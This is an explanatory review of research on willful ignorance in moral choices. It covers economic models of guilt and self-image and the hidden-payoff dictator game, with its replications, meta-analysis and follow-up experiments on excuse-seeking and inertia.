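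By contrast, a neighbour who already believes in the scheme and pays the $10 has a reason to read the leaflet, because it can't add to her duty and might release her from it. The model therefore predicts that people who feel bound by a duty will be drawn to the same leaflet that puts off people who think they have none. We wouldn't expect this difference if people avoided the leaflet simply out of squeamishness.

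### Feelings about the future

Andrew Caplin and John Leahy (2001) extended expected utility theory to cover feelings people have before they know how things will turn out, such as hope and anxiety. These feelings depend on beliefs, so a test result can affect welfare even if it changes no decision.

Trimmer and colleagues use the example of Huntington's disease. A woman with one affected parent has a 50 percent chance of carrying the mutation. After a test, she will put that chance at either 0 or 100 percent. Suppose that her peace of mind is worth 10 if she knows she is healthy, 8 while she is unsure and 0 if she knows she will fall ill. The test gives her 5 on average, which is less than 8, so she would rather not take it. If being unsure were worth only 3 to her, she would take the test. She avoids the test when being unsure feels better to her than the average of the two results.

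In Caplin and Leahy's theory, an untested woman still believes, accurately, that her chance of being healthy is 50 percent. In a different class of models, which Trimmer and colleagues trace to Brunnermeier and Parker, people can partly choose what to believe. She might then persuade herself that she is healthy, and the test would be unwelcome because it could show that she is wrong.

Such anticipation has little bearing on the dictator's own future, since she knows what each option pays her. Botond Kőszegi's *Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice* (2006) is closer to her case. It models the pleasure people take in believing they are capable, which can lead them to avoid both information and tasks that might show otherwise.

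Two studies that Bénabou and Henkel compare suggest that concern for self-image biases people's beliefs in a way that money alone does not. Barron found that people responded equally to good and bad news about an urn that would determine their earnings. Gödker and colleagues found that people remembered an investment's past returns as better than they were if they had chosen the investment themselves, but not if someone else had assigned it to them. If this bias came only from the pleasure of expecting money, it should have appeared in both cases.

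### Learning about oneself from one's own choices

Kőszegi's idea extends easily from ability to character, but it isn't obvious how a woman could learn anything about her own character from pressing a button. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec (2003) proposed treating her as two selves. One chooses, and knows how much she cares about other people. The other has to infer this from what she did. Self-signalling means choosing partly for what one will infer about one's own character from the choice.

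The divided self can be understood as the same person at different times. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so a woman who recalls giving up a dollar may conclude that she is generous. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed this idea in a series of papers that treat identity as a set of beliefs about one's own values and abilities. A good self-image may simply be pleasant, or it may be useful, for instance by keeping someone committed to a cause when her willpower is weak.

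Bénabou and Henkel distinguish two ways this can lead to ignorance. A person may have no idea how generous she is and prefer not to take a test of character that she might fail. Or she may already suspect that she would rather keep the money, and avoid a situation that would make this plain. They think most of the dictators are the second kind, because the choice is simple enough for people to imagine how they would feel about it.

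In *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (final version 2017), Grossman and van der Weele set out to show that ignorance can protect a woman's self-image even when she knows that she chose it. The obvious objection is that if she remembers leaving the button alone, she might be expected to draw the same conclusion about herself as if she had looked and chosen selfishly.

In their model, a person can pay a cost *c* to do something that brings others a benefit *W*, which is either *w* or nothing. She can find out which before deciding. Let θ be the weight she really gives to others and let μ be how much she cares about her self-image. If she acts, her utility is

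θ*W* − *c* + μ · (the weight she would infer from what she did and what she knew)

If she doesn't act, only the self-image term remains. Any cost of looking is subtracted whether or not she acts. Some people are purely selfish and don't care about their image. The rest have weights spread between 0 and 1 and care about their image, but not enough to make the sacrifice for that reason alone.

An invented example with 100 dictators and the usual payoffs illustrates the logic. Twenty dictators are selfish, with a weight of zero. Forty are mildly generous, with a weight of 0.2, and forty are more generous, with a weight of 0.3. The 80 generous dictators each value their self-image at a dollar times the weight they appear to have, so appearing to have a weight of 0.3 is worth 30 cents.

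Now suppose that the mildly generous dictators don't look and take A. The more generous ones look, and take B when it helps the recipient. The selfish ones have no reason to avoid looking, so they look out of curiosity and take A whatever they find. Each combination of choices then reveals something about the person who made it:

| What she did | Who does this | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't look, took A | 40 mildly generous | 0.2 |
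| Looked, found aligned interests, took A | 40 more generous, 20 selfish | 0.2 |
| Looked, found conflicting interests, took B | 40 more generous | 0.3 |
| Looked, found conflicting interests, took A | 20 selfish | 0 |

A mildly generous dictator who doesn't look gets 6.8 in total, 6.6 from the two players' money and 0.2 from her self-image. If she looks and finds that interests are aligned, she gets 7.2. If she finds that they conflict, she would choose B, which gives her 6.3, over A, which gives her 6.2 because choosing it would group her with selfish dictators. Looking therefore gives her 6.75 on average, 5 cents less than not looking.

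She therefore behaves fairly if informed, and would pay up to 5 cents to stay uninformed. The more generous dictators gain 15 cents by looking, and the selfish ones don't mind either way. This is an equilibrium because nobody can do better by changing only her own behaviour.

Ignorance works as an excuse here because mildly generous people choose it, while only selfish people knowingly do harm. The mildly generous dictator can also truthfully tell herself that she would have done the right thing if she had known.

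If the experimenter removed the button and told everyone that interests conflicted, all eighty people who care about the recipient could choose B in equilibrium, leaving only the twenty selfish people choosing A. With the button, forty people stay ignorant. Grossman and van der Weele prove that in their general model, too, more people can choose ignorance than would choose selfishly if they knew the truth. The proof requires that people care enough about their self-image and that enough selfish people look, since curious selfish people make looking a weaker sign of generosity.

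The example depends on that last condition. If only ten of the twenty selfish dictators looked, the other ten would lower the average weight among those who didn't look to 0.16 and raise the average among those who looked and chose A under aligned interests to 0.24. A mildly generous dictator would then get 6.76 by not looking and 6.77 by looking, so she would press the button.

People also choose ignorance only if harm is likely enough. Otherwise, they might look, hoping for good news, and take A even if the news is bad. If harm is as likely as not and the button is free, they stay ignorant only if doing so gives them a self-image more than half as good as the one from looking and finding that interests are aligned.

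The same 100 people could also settle into a different equilibrium. If everyone took a refusal to look as proof of complete selfishness, the mildly generous would look, and nobody who cared about her self-image would have a reason to stop looking. Grossman and van der Weele say that only evidence can show which equilibrium people are in. The theory is harder to refute because it allows widespread ignorance in one group and none in another with the same values.

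### What self-signalling predicts

In an outcome-based model, people care only about who gets what, so a fair-minded person needs the information before she chooses and has no use for it afterwards. If the experimenter makes each dictator say what she would do in each state before she can look, this model predicts that more people will stay ignorant. A self-signalling model can predict the opposite, because a dictator who has stated her choice for the conflicting-interest state has already revealed what she is like and no longer has a reason to avoid the information. That prediction depends on most people being curious when they have no reason to avoid the answer.

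Outcome-based models also imply that nobody would pay to know less, whereas self-signalling implies that the mildly generous dictator would. Grossman and van der Weele's own experiments supported self-signalling on both points.

Self-image is harder to separate from social pressure, because the equations are the same whether the observer is the dictator herself or her neighbour. The difference is that a dictator who worried only about her neighbour's opinion could look in secret and plead ignorance afterwards, but she can't hide from herself that she looked. Grossman and van der Weele therefore rely on the privacy of their experiments, in which recipients never learned whether the dictator had looked. They concede that some participants may still have cared about the experimenter's opinion.

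### Telling the motives apart

All these accounts can explain a refusal to look, and the price someone would pay for ignorance doesn't establish which one is right. In the simple guilt model, a dictator would pay at most 50 cents to avoid looking, since she can always look and give up a dollar in the half of cases where it matters. The same limit applies if she foresees that looking will change her values. Concern for self-image sets no fixed limit, but the price stays below 50 cents if looking gives her a better self-image on average than not looking, as it does in the example.

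Even a person's informed choice may not show why she would rather stay ignorant. Suppose a dictator has a weight of 0.1 and would feel guilt of 2 if she knowingly did harm. She would pay up to 30 cents to stay ignorant, and would choose B if she had to look. The same is true of the dictator in the earlier example whose weight would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, so an observer could not tell the two apart by anything they do in this game.

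If people can look only after their choice is final, a painful fact still hurts, but it no longer threatens their values or their self-image. In Grossman and van der Weele's experiment, 71 percent of the 17 dictators who had committed to A in both states chose to look. That counts against the simple guilt model as a general explanation, although the sample is tiny and people who commit to A in both states may feel less guilt than most. The result doesn't help to distinguish whether people avoid information to protect their self-image or to prevent a change in their values.

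For that, researchers would have to see whether exposure changes later, unrelated choices. They could ask people how much they would pay to stay ignorant, then show the payoffs to a random half of those willing to pay. A week later, everyone would divide money with a new stranger, with all the payoffs in view. If the information had raised someone's weight from 0.1 to 0.5, she should be more generous than people who never saw it. If she had only wanted to escape guilt about the first recipient, her weight would still be 0.1 and she should be about as generous as they are.

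The first choice could affect the second. A person who knowingly took A might give more later to make up for it, which psychologists call moral cleansing. One who took B might feel entitled to be selfish next time, or might conclude that she is generous and keep acting that way. To avoid this, the experimenter could show people the payoffs from a game in which someone else had already chosen.

A null result would be hard to interpret even then, because looking might make someone care more about only that one recipient, or only for a few minutes. Bénabou and Henkel discuss the related idea that people avoid requests for money because they don't want to give but fear they will be tempted to. Bénabou and Henkel suspect that this temptation usually comes from shame at behaving selfishly. If so, an apparent brief change of values is usually a concern for self-image.

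Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, review the experiments and conclude that inattention, limited memory and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizeable share of the ignorance, alongside these motives.

### A defect or a legitimate concern?

Each of these models adds something to the person's utility that the table of payoffs leaves out, which makes avoidance rational by her own standard. Whether she ought to have such a utility is a separate question.

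The two guilty dictators from the start of this section both refuse to look, but the consequences differ. The one with *g* = 0.6 would take A whatever she learned, so her ignorance costs the recipient nothing and saves her from guilt that would have done no good. The one with *g* = 2 would have switched to B. If she looks, the recipient gets $5 in either state, but if she doesn't, he gets $3 on average. Not looking saves her 50 cents and costs him $2, on average.

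That is a reason to call her guilt defective. Guilt is useful because it stops people from harming each other, and hers fails to do that if she avoids learning about the harm. Most people do think it worse to harm someone knowingly than by accident, but she could have found out. The woman who declines the Huntington's test has a much better case for not knowing, at least when nothing can be done about the disease and nobody else is relying on the answer.

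If the ideal of Nyborg's consumer is to do whatever would be best for society if everyone did it, she should apply that test to reading the leaflet as well as to paying for electricity. A society in which everyone read the leaflet would presumably support more of the schemes that work, so by her own principle she may have a duty to read it.

Ignorance can help a person's self-image if she only wants to believe that she is generous, but it doesn't help her if she wants to be generous. The model doesn't require her to deceive herself. A mildly generous dictator who stays ignorant correctly infers that her weight is 0.2. *Willful ignorance and self-deception*, a philosophical article, argues on other grounds that the two are distinct psychological kinds.

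Real people may not be so clear-sighted. Bénabou and Henkel cite evidence that people who hide behind fairly transparent excuses feel less responsible for the selfish results. A dictator who ends up believing she is more generous than she is may make worse decisions because of that mistake. The model's defence of her refusal to look doesn't cover the mistake, because it assumes she draws the right conclusion from not having looked.

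## The hidden-payoff dictator game and its replications

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) questioned whether generosity in the dictator game reflects concern for how money is distributed, as economists had often assumed. If dictators give because they want strangers to have more money, they should keep giving when a selfish choice is easier to excuse. The researchers ran one treatment in which dictators knew exactly what each option would pay, and three that weakened the link between a dictator's choice and what the recipient received.

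### The original experiment

Each dictator played once, at a computer. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the other player $1, while option B paid each of them $5. In the baseline treatment, dictators could see both players' payoffs, and Spiekermann reports that 74 percent chose B.

The hidden-information treatment was the game with the button. Forty-four percent of dictators didn't press it, and 86 percent of those took A.

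Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment with the same main title as the original, repeated the experiment with a different procedure. They print both sets of results, which give the percentage of dictators choosing B in each situation:

| | Dana and colleagues | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs shown, interests conflict | 74% | 78% |
| Payoffs hidden, interests conflict: everyone | 37% | 22% |
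| Payoffs hidden, interests conflict: those who looked | 75% | 40% |
| Payoffs hidden, interests conflict: those who didn't look | 0% | 0% |
| Payoffs hidden, interests aligned: everyone | 19% | 0% |

The main result is the fall from 74 to 37 percent. The 37 percent covers every dictator in the conflicting-interest state, whether or not they looked. This makes the comparison fair, because the experimenters decided who could stay ignorant. The contrast between 75 percent among those who looked and zero among those who didn't is much less informative, because the dictators chose which group to be in.

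These percentages describe very few people. They are consistent with 16 dictators in each state. If so, eight of the 16 in the conflicting-interest state looked and six of those chose B, while the eight who didn't look all chose A. Six out of 16 is compatible with a true rate of choosing B between about 15 and 65 percent.

The counts also allow a rough estimate of how many people changed their behaviour. If the 16 resembled the baseline group, about 12 of them would have chosen B if the screen had shown them the payoffs, but only six chose it. The other six who would have chosen B are probably among the eight who didn't look, which would mean that most of those eight would have been fair if informed.

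Some choices look like noise. In the aligned-interest state, choosing B instead of A costs the dictator $1 and the recipient $4, yet one of the ten dictators who had looked chose B, perhaps by mistake or out of spite. Two of the six who hadn't looked also chose B. They may have wanted to reduce inequality, since the average gap between the players is $2 under B and $3 under A, but a person would have to dislike inequality a great deal to give up a dollar for that.

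The hidden-information treatment was also more complicated than the baseline, because dictators had to understand two payoff tables and the odds of each rather than a single table. Confusion could explain some of the fall in fair choices. A better comparison group would read about both tables and then be told automatically which one applied.

### Sharing the blame and running out of time

The other two treatments had nothing to do with a button. Regner (2016), in *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room*, describes how they worked.

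In one treatment, two dictators shared a single recipient. If both chose the selfish option, each dictator got $6 and the recipient got $1. Otherwise, all three got $5. Dictators chose the selfish option more often than in the baseline.

A theory in which people care only about outcomes can explain a little of this change. Suppose a dictator gives every other player's money a weight of *a*. In the baseline, she prefers B if *a* is above 1/4. With a second dictator, her choice matters only when the other one chooses A. Choosing B then gives the recipient $4 more but costs both dictators $1, so she prefers B if *a* is above 1/3. Only people with a weight between 1/4 and 1/3 therefore have an outcome-based reason to switch to A. The dictators can't hide from the recipient either, because a recipient who gets $1 knows that both chose A, but each dictator now has someone to share the blame with.

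In the plausible-deniability treatment, if the dictator had not chosen by a random moment around four seconds in, the computer cut her off and picked one of the two outcomes with equal probability. The recipient never learned whether the dictator or the computer had decided. A dictator could choose the selfish option, A, and let the recipient suspect the computer, or she could wait and leave the outcome to chance. Someone who cares only about outcomes should never wait, because waiting gives her only a 50% chance of the one she prefers. But several dictators let the time run out, although they appear to have had long enough to choose, and more of the dictators chose selfishly than in the baseline.

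Regner reran the baseline and found that a third of dictators took A, close to the original 26 percent. He then used both treatments in a trust game. A first player could take a safe payoff of 2 for each player or let a second player choose between the usual options, (5, 5) and (6, 1). Only one of 16 second players chose selfishly when the situation was transparent. When two second players shared responsibility, nine of 20 did. With the timer, eight of the 20 who decided in time chose selfishly, and four others let the computer choose.

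Even people who had just been trusted seem to have used the excuse. But when Regner's participants swapped roles and played again, selfish choices in the transparent version rose to three of 16, so the first-round figure was probably a little low. He also describes a study by van der Weele and colleagues that used the timer in a trust game with larger sums and found no effect. The evidence for plausible deniability is weaker than the evidence for hidden information, which many more experiments have tested.

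### Is the preference for fairness illusory?

The subtitle of the 2007 paper describes its results as demonstrating "an illusory preference for fairness". Larson and Capra quote the paper's claim that people may feel "compelled to give due to situational factors, while not really valuing the corresponding outcome".

The data refute the simplest theories of generosity. A dictator who cared only about the payoffs, and enough about the recipient's to choose B, would always press a free button. Roughly three quarters of dictators chose B when informed, so at least that share should have pressed it, and curiosity might have added others, but only 56 percent pressed it.

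"Illusory" is still too strong for the group as a whole. By the estimate above, about half of the people who would have been fair when informed were also fair when they could easily have avoided the information. Curiosity can explain why a selfish person would look, but not why six of the eight who found a conflict then gave up a dollar. A few of them may have looked hoping for good news and felt obliged to be fair when they found a conflict, but some dictators presumably wanted to know because they wanted to do the right thing.

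It is also unclear whether the other half lacked a real preference for fairness. As Spiekermann and Weiss suggest, some may sincerely believe that fairness demands a sacrifice only when the harm is certain. Others may care about the recipient a little, but not enough to give up a dollar. The 2007 paper concludes that many people dislike appearing unfair to others or to themselves. Somebody who dislikes appearing unfair to herself must think that unfairness is bad. That standard has little influence on her when she can avoid applying it, but she does hold it, so her preference is better described as conditional than as illusory.

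### Folders instead of a button

Larson and Capra designed their experiment to rule out two explanations for why a dictator might not press the button. She might want to collect her money and leave without taking a moment to press it, or she might feel that causing harm by inaction is less wrong than causing it by acting.

The study included 54 students at Emory University, half of whom were recipients. Each dictator in the hidden-payoff condition had two folders, one labelled as revealing the other player's payoffs and the other as not revealing them. She had to open one of them, and both took the same time and effort to open. The dictators collected their own cash from envelopes so that neither the recipients nor the experimenters would know who had chosen what.

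Fifty-three percent of dictators opened the folder that kept the payoffs hidden, and all of them chose A. In the conflicting-interest state, 22 percent chose B, compared with 78 percent when dictators had no choice but to know the payoffs. The two folders were equally easy to open, so laziness and impatience can't explain why dictators chose the one that hid the payoffs.

The groups were even smaller than in the original. The percentages fit two groups of nine dictators, with seven choosing B in the informed group and two in the group whose payoffs were hidden. Larson and Capra report a p-value of 0.028, meaning that chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3 percent of the time. With nine people in each group, that figure matches a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test gives about 0.057, just above the conventional threshold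 of 0.05.

Their result for people who looked and found a conflict also differs from the original. Only 40 percent chose B, compared with 75 percent in 2007. Larson and Capra suggest that these dictators felt less guilty because the recipient couldn't tell whether they had looked. But the 40 percent appears to be two people out of five. The two experiments together probably included only 13 people who looked and found a conflict, and eight of them chose B.

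Privacy was also imperfect, because the baseline instructions told dictators to sign a payment form stating how much they had taken, using a student or Social Security number instead of a name. Since A and B paid different amounts, a dictator could have worried that someone would trace her choice. That worry might have made dictators more generous in both conditions, but it is unlikely to have created the gap between the conditions.

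According to the paper, each envelope held both players' money, and the dictator took out her own share and put the rest in a blank envelope for the recipient. A dictator who had chosen not to look would then have seen, moments after deciding, whether the rest was $1 or $5. If she expected this, she can't have been trying to avoid knowing what she had done. Not looking would only have let her say that she hadn't known at the time, which fits a wish for an excuse better than a fear of painful facts. However, the baseline instructions describe the envelopes somewhat differently, and many dictators may not have thought that far ahead.

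### What happens in larger samples

The original experiment was small and its result striking, but the effect shrank when other researchers repeated it. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from variations on the same design, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40 percent of participants avoided information they could easily have had. When people could avoid the information, the share of altruistic choices was 15.6 percentage points lower than when they were given it.

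The rate of ignorance is close to the original 44 percent, but the effect on behaviour is less than half the original 37 points and just over a quarter of Larson and Capra's 56. In a small study, a difference usually has to be large to be statistically significant, and journals have tended to prefer significant results, so early estimates of a real effect are often too high.

Each treatment effect compares people who could avoid the information with people who received it. Vu's early extended abstract on the meta-analysis, *Willful ignorance*, reports a combined odds ratio of −0.89, where the odds are the number of altruistic choices divided by the number of selfish ones. An odds ratio can't be negative, so this must be its natural logarithm, and the ratio itself is about 0.41, with a 95 percent interval from 0.32 to 0.53. If 60 of every 100 informed people chose altruistically, a ratio of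 0.41 would mean that about 38 of every 100 people who could avoid the information did so. That drop of about 22 percentage points is larger than the 15.6 points in the final article.

Results varied from study to study. Vu tested whether the variation could be explained by whether the participants were students, which country they were in, or whether the study had been published, and none of these explained it. Comparing published with unpublished studies is a partial check for publication bias, the distortion that arises when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Here it gives only limited reassurance. The estimated difference between the two groups was 0.32 on the logarithmic scale, which is more than a third of the main effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The check also can't include unpublished studies that nobody found.

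Participants in these studies made an average of about five decisions each, so counting decisions overstates the amount of evidence. We learn less about people in general from five choices by one person than from one choice by each of five people.

The two main averages also give a rough estimate of how many people who stay ignorant would have acted differently if informed. Suppose that everyone who avoids the information acts selfishly, and that having the option changes nobody else's behaviour. If 40 percent of people avoid the information and the share acting altruistically falls by 15.6 points, then about two in five of those who stayed ignorant would have acted altruistically if informed. The rest would have been selfish anyway. The corresponding figure in the original experiment was about six in eight. The designs differed, but the comparison suggests that the original experiment exaggerated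 how often ignorance changes what people do. Vu and colleagues also report evidence consistent with excuse-seeking, meaning that people stay ignorant to have a reason for acting selfishly.

### Twenty countries

Nearly all of this evidence came from Western countries. Molho, Soraperra, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, tested 7,978 people in countries including Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya, Japan and Colombia. The researchers committed to an analysis plan before collecting data, which leaves much less room for choosing a favourable result afterwards.

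The study had three conditions. In one, participants chose privately and with full information. In the hidden-information condition, they could avoid learning how their choice would affect the other person. In the public condition, they had full information and knew that the researchers would publish their choices online under pseudonyms for the other participants to see.

University of Amsterdam's *Guilt makes us more prosocial* (2025) reports that 60 percent of participants chose the fairer option when they had the information, and 41 percent did when they could avoid it. The 19-point difference is slightly larger than the average in the meta-analysis. It corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.46, close to the 0.41 in Vu's early abstract. Such close agreement from a large study with a fixed plan is a good reason to think that publication bias did not create the effect.

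Dolan (2025) reports in *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity* that the effect appeared in all 20 countries, although the overall level of generosity varied. The size of the effect also varied. In the research briefing *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, Molho calls the reasons for this variation an open question.

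Some of the variation between countries may be due to chance. The country samples ranged from 371 people in Kenya to 466 in Egypt. If each person took part in one condition and the conditions were equal in size, a typical country had about 130 people in each. The margin of error on its information effect would then be around 12 points either way, so countries with measured effects of 10 and 25 points might have the same true effect. The study is much better evidence that people in many cultures use ignorance than for any ranking of those cultures.

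Publicity slightly raised generosity in some countries and slightly lowered it in others, and the average effect fell within a range the researchers had defined beforehand as negligible. Even people who were especially prone to shame hardly responded. This is evidence against the idea that people are fair in this game mainly to impress others, but pseudonymous strangers are a weak audience. Molho notes that people who can track someone's reputation and act on it might matter far more. The public condition also always came with full information, so the study doesn't show whether people would be less willing to stay ignorant if others could see them do it.

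The evidence for guilt comes from a questionnaire that asked people how they would feel after offences such as lying, damaging property or committing fraud. People who leaned towards guilt rather than shame responded more strongly to the information, but countries that leaned towards guilt did not. The individual result fits a model in which people feel guilty only if they know they are doing harm. If an even chance of doing harm troubled the most guilt-prone people enough to make them look at the information, giving it to them would hardly change their choices.

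But the researchers varied what people knew, not how prone they were to guilt, and people who are more prone to guilt may also care more about strangers. Knowing how a choice affects someone can also prompt kindness as well as guilt. The experiment shows that information makes people more generous, but it doesn't show which emotion is responsible, so the paper's title claims more than the experiment supports.

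### The same person, with and without the excuse

Most of the experiments described so far compare different groups, so they can only estimate how many individuals would be fair if informed and selfish if allowed not to know. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) had each participant divide money between themselves and a charity in both situations, once with every payoff visible and once with the charity's payoff hidden unless they chose to reveal it for free.

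Seventeen percent of participants were fair when informed and selfish when they could avoid knowing. Three percent did the reverse, which roughly indicates how many people simply choose differently on different occasions. Sixty-one percent were fair both times and 19 percent were selfish both times. When participants could avoid knowing, 22.5 percent chose not to look, well below the 40 percent in the meta-analysis, and the share of selfish choices rose by 12 points.

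In a second version, the same people divided money between two charities, with nothing at stake for themselves and so no selfishness to excuse. One option produced more money in total, while the other was more equal. About 20 percent still declined to reveal a hidden payoff, and their choices shifted by 12.5 points towards the option that looked better without it. The pattern of behaviour in the original game is therefore not enough to prove that people were looking for an excuse to be selfish. They may still have been, because the same amount of ignorance can come from different motives.

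Part of the difficulty comes from the payoffs. When the recipient's money is hidden, A pays the dictator a dollar more than B, and nothing she can see favours B. She would take A whether she didn't look because she was bored or because she wanted to avoid a hard choice. Pesch and colleagues criticise the meta-analysis on this point, since it treats the selfish choices of people who stay ignorant as a sign that selfishness drove their ignorance.

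The game also doesn't show whether looking changed anyone's values. A dictator who looks and then chooses B may have cared about strangers all along, or she may have begun to care when she saw the $1. The second explanation is less likely because she learns so little by looking. Before pressing the button, she already knows that one option will leave the recipient with $1 and the other with $5, and pressing it tells her only which is which. She learns nothing about who the recipient is or what the money would mean to him. So little information can easily trigger a concern she already has, but it seems unlikely to give her a new one.

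## Experiments on why people stay ignorant

A dictator who takes A without pressing the button may want an excuse for being selfish. She may also be indifferent, meaning she would take A whatever the button revealed. Or she may stay ignorant through inertia, because she is lazy, distracted or confused, and would have acted on the information if she had seen it. Her choice looks the same in each case, so researchers had to change the game to tell these explanations apart.

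### When doing nothing means not knowing

In the original game, a dictator who doesn't click the button stays ignorant. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, varied this default. The share of dictators who stayed ignorant was 45 percent when they had to click to learn the payoffs, 25 percent when they had to click whether to learn them or not, and only 3 percent when they would see the payoffs unless they clicked to stay ignorant.

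This result is hard to explain with the simple guilt model, in which ignorance can be worth up to 50 cents to a dictator, because a click takes almost no effort. Self-image explains it better, since a dictator who passes over a button can tell herself that she never gave it much thought, but clicking to keep the payoffs hidden is plainly a decision. Ignorance may be a good excuse only for someone who can stay ignorant without actively choosing to. Grossman concludes that people's use of moral wiggle room is "not merely an artifact", although circumstances can strengthen or weaken it.

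The default affects whether people look even when they don't need an excuse, which suggests that protecting an excuse isn't the only reason it matters. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tried a game in which both options paid the dictator 50 cents and only the recipient's payment varied, so looking could never oblige the dictator to give anything up. In the ordinary version, where dictators could choose A or B straight away, 47 percent still didn't look. When they first had to say whether they wanted to look, 25 percent declined.

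Changing the default therefore lowered ignorance by 22 percentage points when dictators had nothing to excuse. In a later study with the usual conflict of interest, the same change lowered it by 44 points, from 65 to 21 percent. On these figures, inertia accounts for about half of the default's effect. The other half appears only when looking might cost the dictator money, which fits the idea that deliberately refusing to look is a poor excuse. This split is rough because the studies were run more than a year apart and the later one accepted only online workers with better records.

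Some participants may have stayed ignorant because they clicked at random. Random clickers would stay ignorant two times in three in the ordinary version, where people choose among A, B and a reveal button, and half the time in the version that asks only whether to look. But when Exley and Kessler showed people the payoffs in games without a conflict, 92 percent chose the option that was better for the recipient. Random clickers would choose that option half the time, so they can't have made up more than about 16 percent of participants. At most, they would account for about 11 percentage points of ignorance in the ordinary version and 8 in the look-only version, which leaves most of the ignorance unexplained.

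Small details of the screen can greatly affect how many people stay ignorant. Grossman and Hua describe a recent experiment in which ignorance fell sharply when dictators decided about the information and the money on separate screens, although ignorance was still the default. Yet in Grossman's earlier work, the rates were nearly identical with one screen and with two. Across 14 published studies of the game, Grossman and Hua found rates of ignorance from 16 to 73 percent, so a single rate is weak evidence of how many people want not to know.

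### Who chooses to look

Another approach compares dictators who chose to look with dictators whom the experimenter told. If only inertia keeps people ignorant, and lazy people are as generous as everyone else, then those who press the button are an ordinary sample and should be fair as often as those who were told. If people who are tempted to be selfish avoid the button, those who press it should be fair more often than those who were told.

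People who ask about the consequences of their actions are on average more generous than people who are told. *Ignorance by Choice*, the meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, uses this comparison as evidence for excuse-seeking. Grossman and van der Weele call the pattern "sorting" and count it among the findings that a theory of willful ignorance has to explain.

Sorting is good evidence that ignorance isn't purely accidental. But indifferent people have no reason to press the button either, and their absence would make those who do press it look more generous. This makes it hard to separate indifferent people from excuse-seekers.

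Suppose that 60 of every 100 people would be fair if told, and that 40 stay ignorant and take A when looking is optional. If those 40 were a random sample who stayed ignorant out of inertia, 60 percent of the people who looked would be fair, and the number of fair choices would fall from 60 to 36. If the 40 were all selfish people who would take A even if told, everyone who looked would be fair, and the number would stay at 60. The meta-analysis's average fall of 15.6 percentage points would leave about 44 fair choices among the 60 people who looked, or 74 percent.

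Seventy-four percent is well above 60 percent, so there is sorting. An excuse-seeking theory can explain it, but so can a mixture with no excuse-seekers, made up of 26 people who stay ignorant through inertia and 14 selfish people who don't care. That mixture produces exactly the same fall in fair choices and the same 74 percent.

A 2024 experiment with the ultimatum game shows how misleading the comparison can be. It tested whether people avoid learning that someone has treated them unfairly because they would then feel an urge to punish him. In the experiment, 1,370 Americans played the responder, who can accept or reject a split, and each was offered either 10 or 30 cents. Some knew that the other player was dividing a dollar. Others knew only that he had either a dollar or a smaller sum that made the offer an even split, and they could find out which for free.

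Of the people given the choice, 53 percent didn't find out whether the offer was unfair, and only 6 percent of that group rejected it. Among those who looked and found that it was unfair, 39 percent rejected it, compared with 19 percent of those who had known from the start. This 20-point gap indicates a great deal of sorting, in that people more inclined to reject an unfair offer were also more likely to look.

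But the option of staying ignorant didn't reduce punishment. Responders who had the option rejected 21.3 percent of unfair offers overall, compared with 18.6 percent among those without it, and the confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the people who stayed ignorant would apparently have accepted the offer anyway. Or ignorance may have kept some people from punishing while looking made others readier to punish, so that the two effects cancelled out. The researchers had suggested beforehand that someone who takes the trouble to find out may feel obliged to act on the answer.

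In the dictator game, by contrast, people make fewer fair choices when they can stay ignorant. Indifference can't explain the drop, because indifferent people would have chosen selfishly even with full information. The drop must come from inertia, excuse-seeking or both.

### Removing the need for an excuse

Researchers have often estimated how common excuse-seeking is by subtracting the share of people who are selfish when informed from the share who stay ignorant. In the first of Exley and Kessler's six studies, 67 percent of dictators stayed ignorant, while about 33 percent of the informed dictators were selfish. The difference is 34 points, so about half of the dictators who stayed ignorant would apparently have been fair if they had known.

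Exley and Kessler point out that this subtraction can both overcount and undercount excuse-seekers. It counts a fair-minded person who may not look because she is lazy, and is then pleasantly surprised that she can take the larger payment without knowing that it hurts anyone. It also misses a selfish person who would take A in any case but feels better for not knowing.

They instead kept the states, the hidden payoffs and the button, but gave the dictator's payment to somebody else. In this control condition, the participant divides money between two strangers, so neither option benefits her. If she wants to see herself as fair, she can look and choose the fair option without losing money. She may still not look, but she can't be doing it to protect her self-image while making more money.

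Ignorance fell in every study when people had nothing to gain themselves, though not by much. Across all six studies, an average of 67 percent of people didn't look when their own money was at stake, compared with 52 percent when they were dividing money between strangers. So a little under a quarter of the ignorance depended on having a selfish choice to excuse, with estimates from individual studies ranging from 14 to 34 percent. The older method would have put the share between 40 and 56 percent in the five studies where Exley and Kessler could apply it.

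People might have paid less attention to a game in which they earned nothing. To check this, Exley and Kessler ran a version in which the participant received both payments herself. If she didn't look, the best she could do was take A, for an average of 90 cents. If she looked, she could take whichever option had the larger total and earn $1.05 on average. Fifty-five percent didn't look, compared with 56 percent of people in the same study who were dividing money between strangers.

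More than half of the participants therefore gave up an expected 15 cents, a sixth of what they would earn without looking, by not pressing a free button. They had no one to be unfair to, and they presumably cared about their own money. This is the clearest evidence that much of the apparent willful ignorance in these games isn't willful.

Some participants in the control condition may have stayed ignorant for other reasons. They might not have wanted to choose between two strangers, or to learn that they couldn't give both of them the larger amount. In two studies, Exley and Kessler changed the payoffs to remove both problems, and the share who didn't look fell from 54 to 44 percent. Those reasons might explain the difference.

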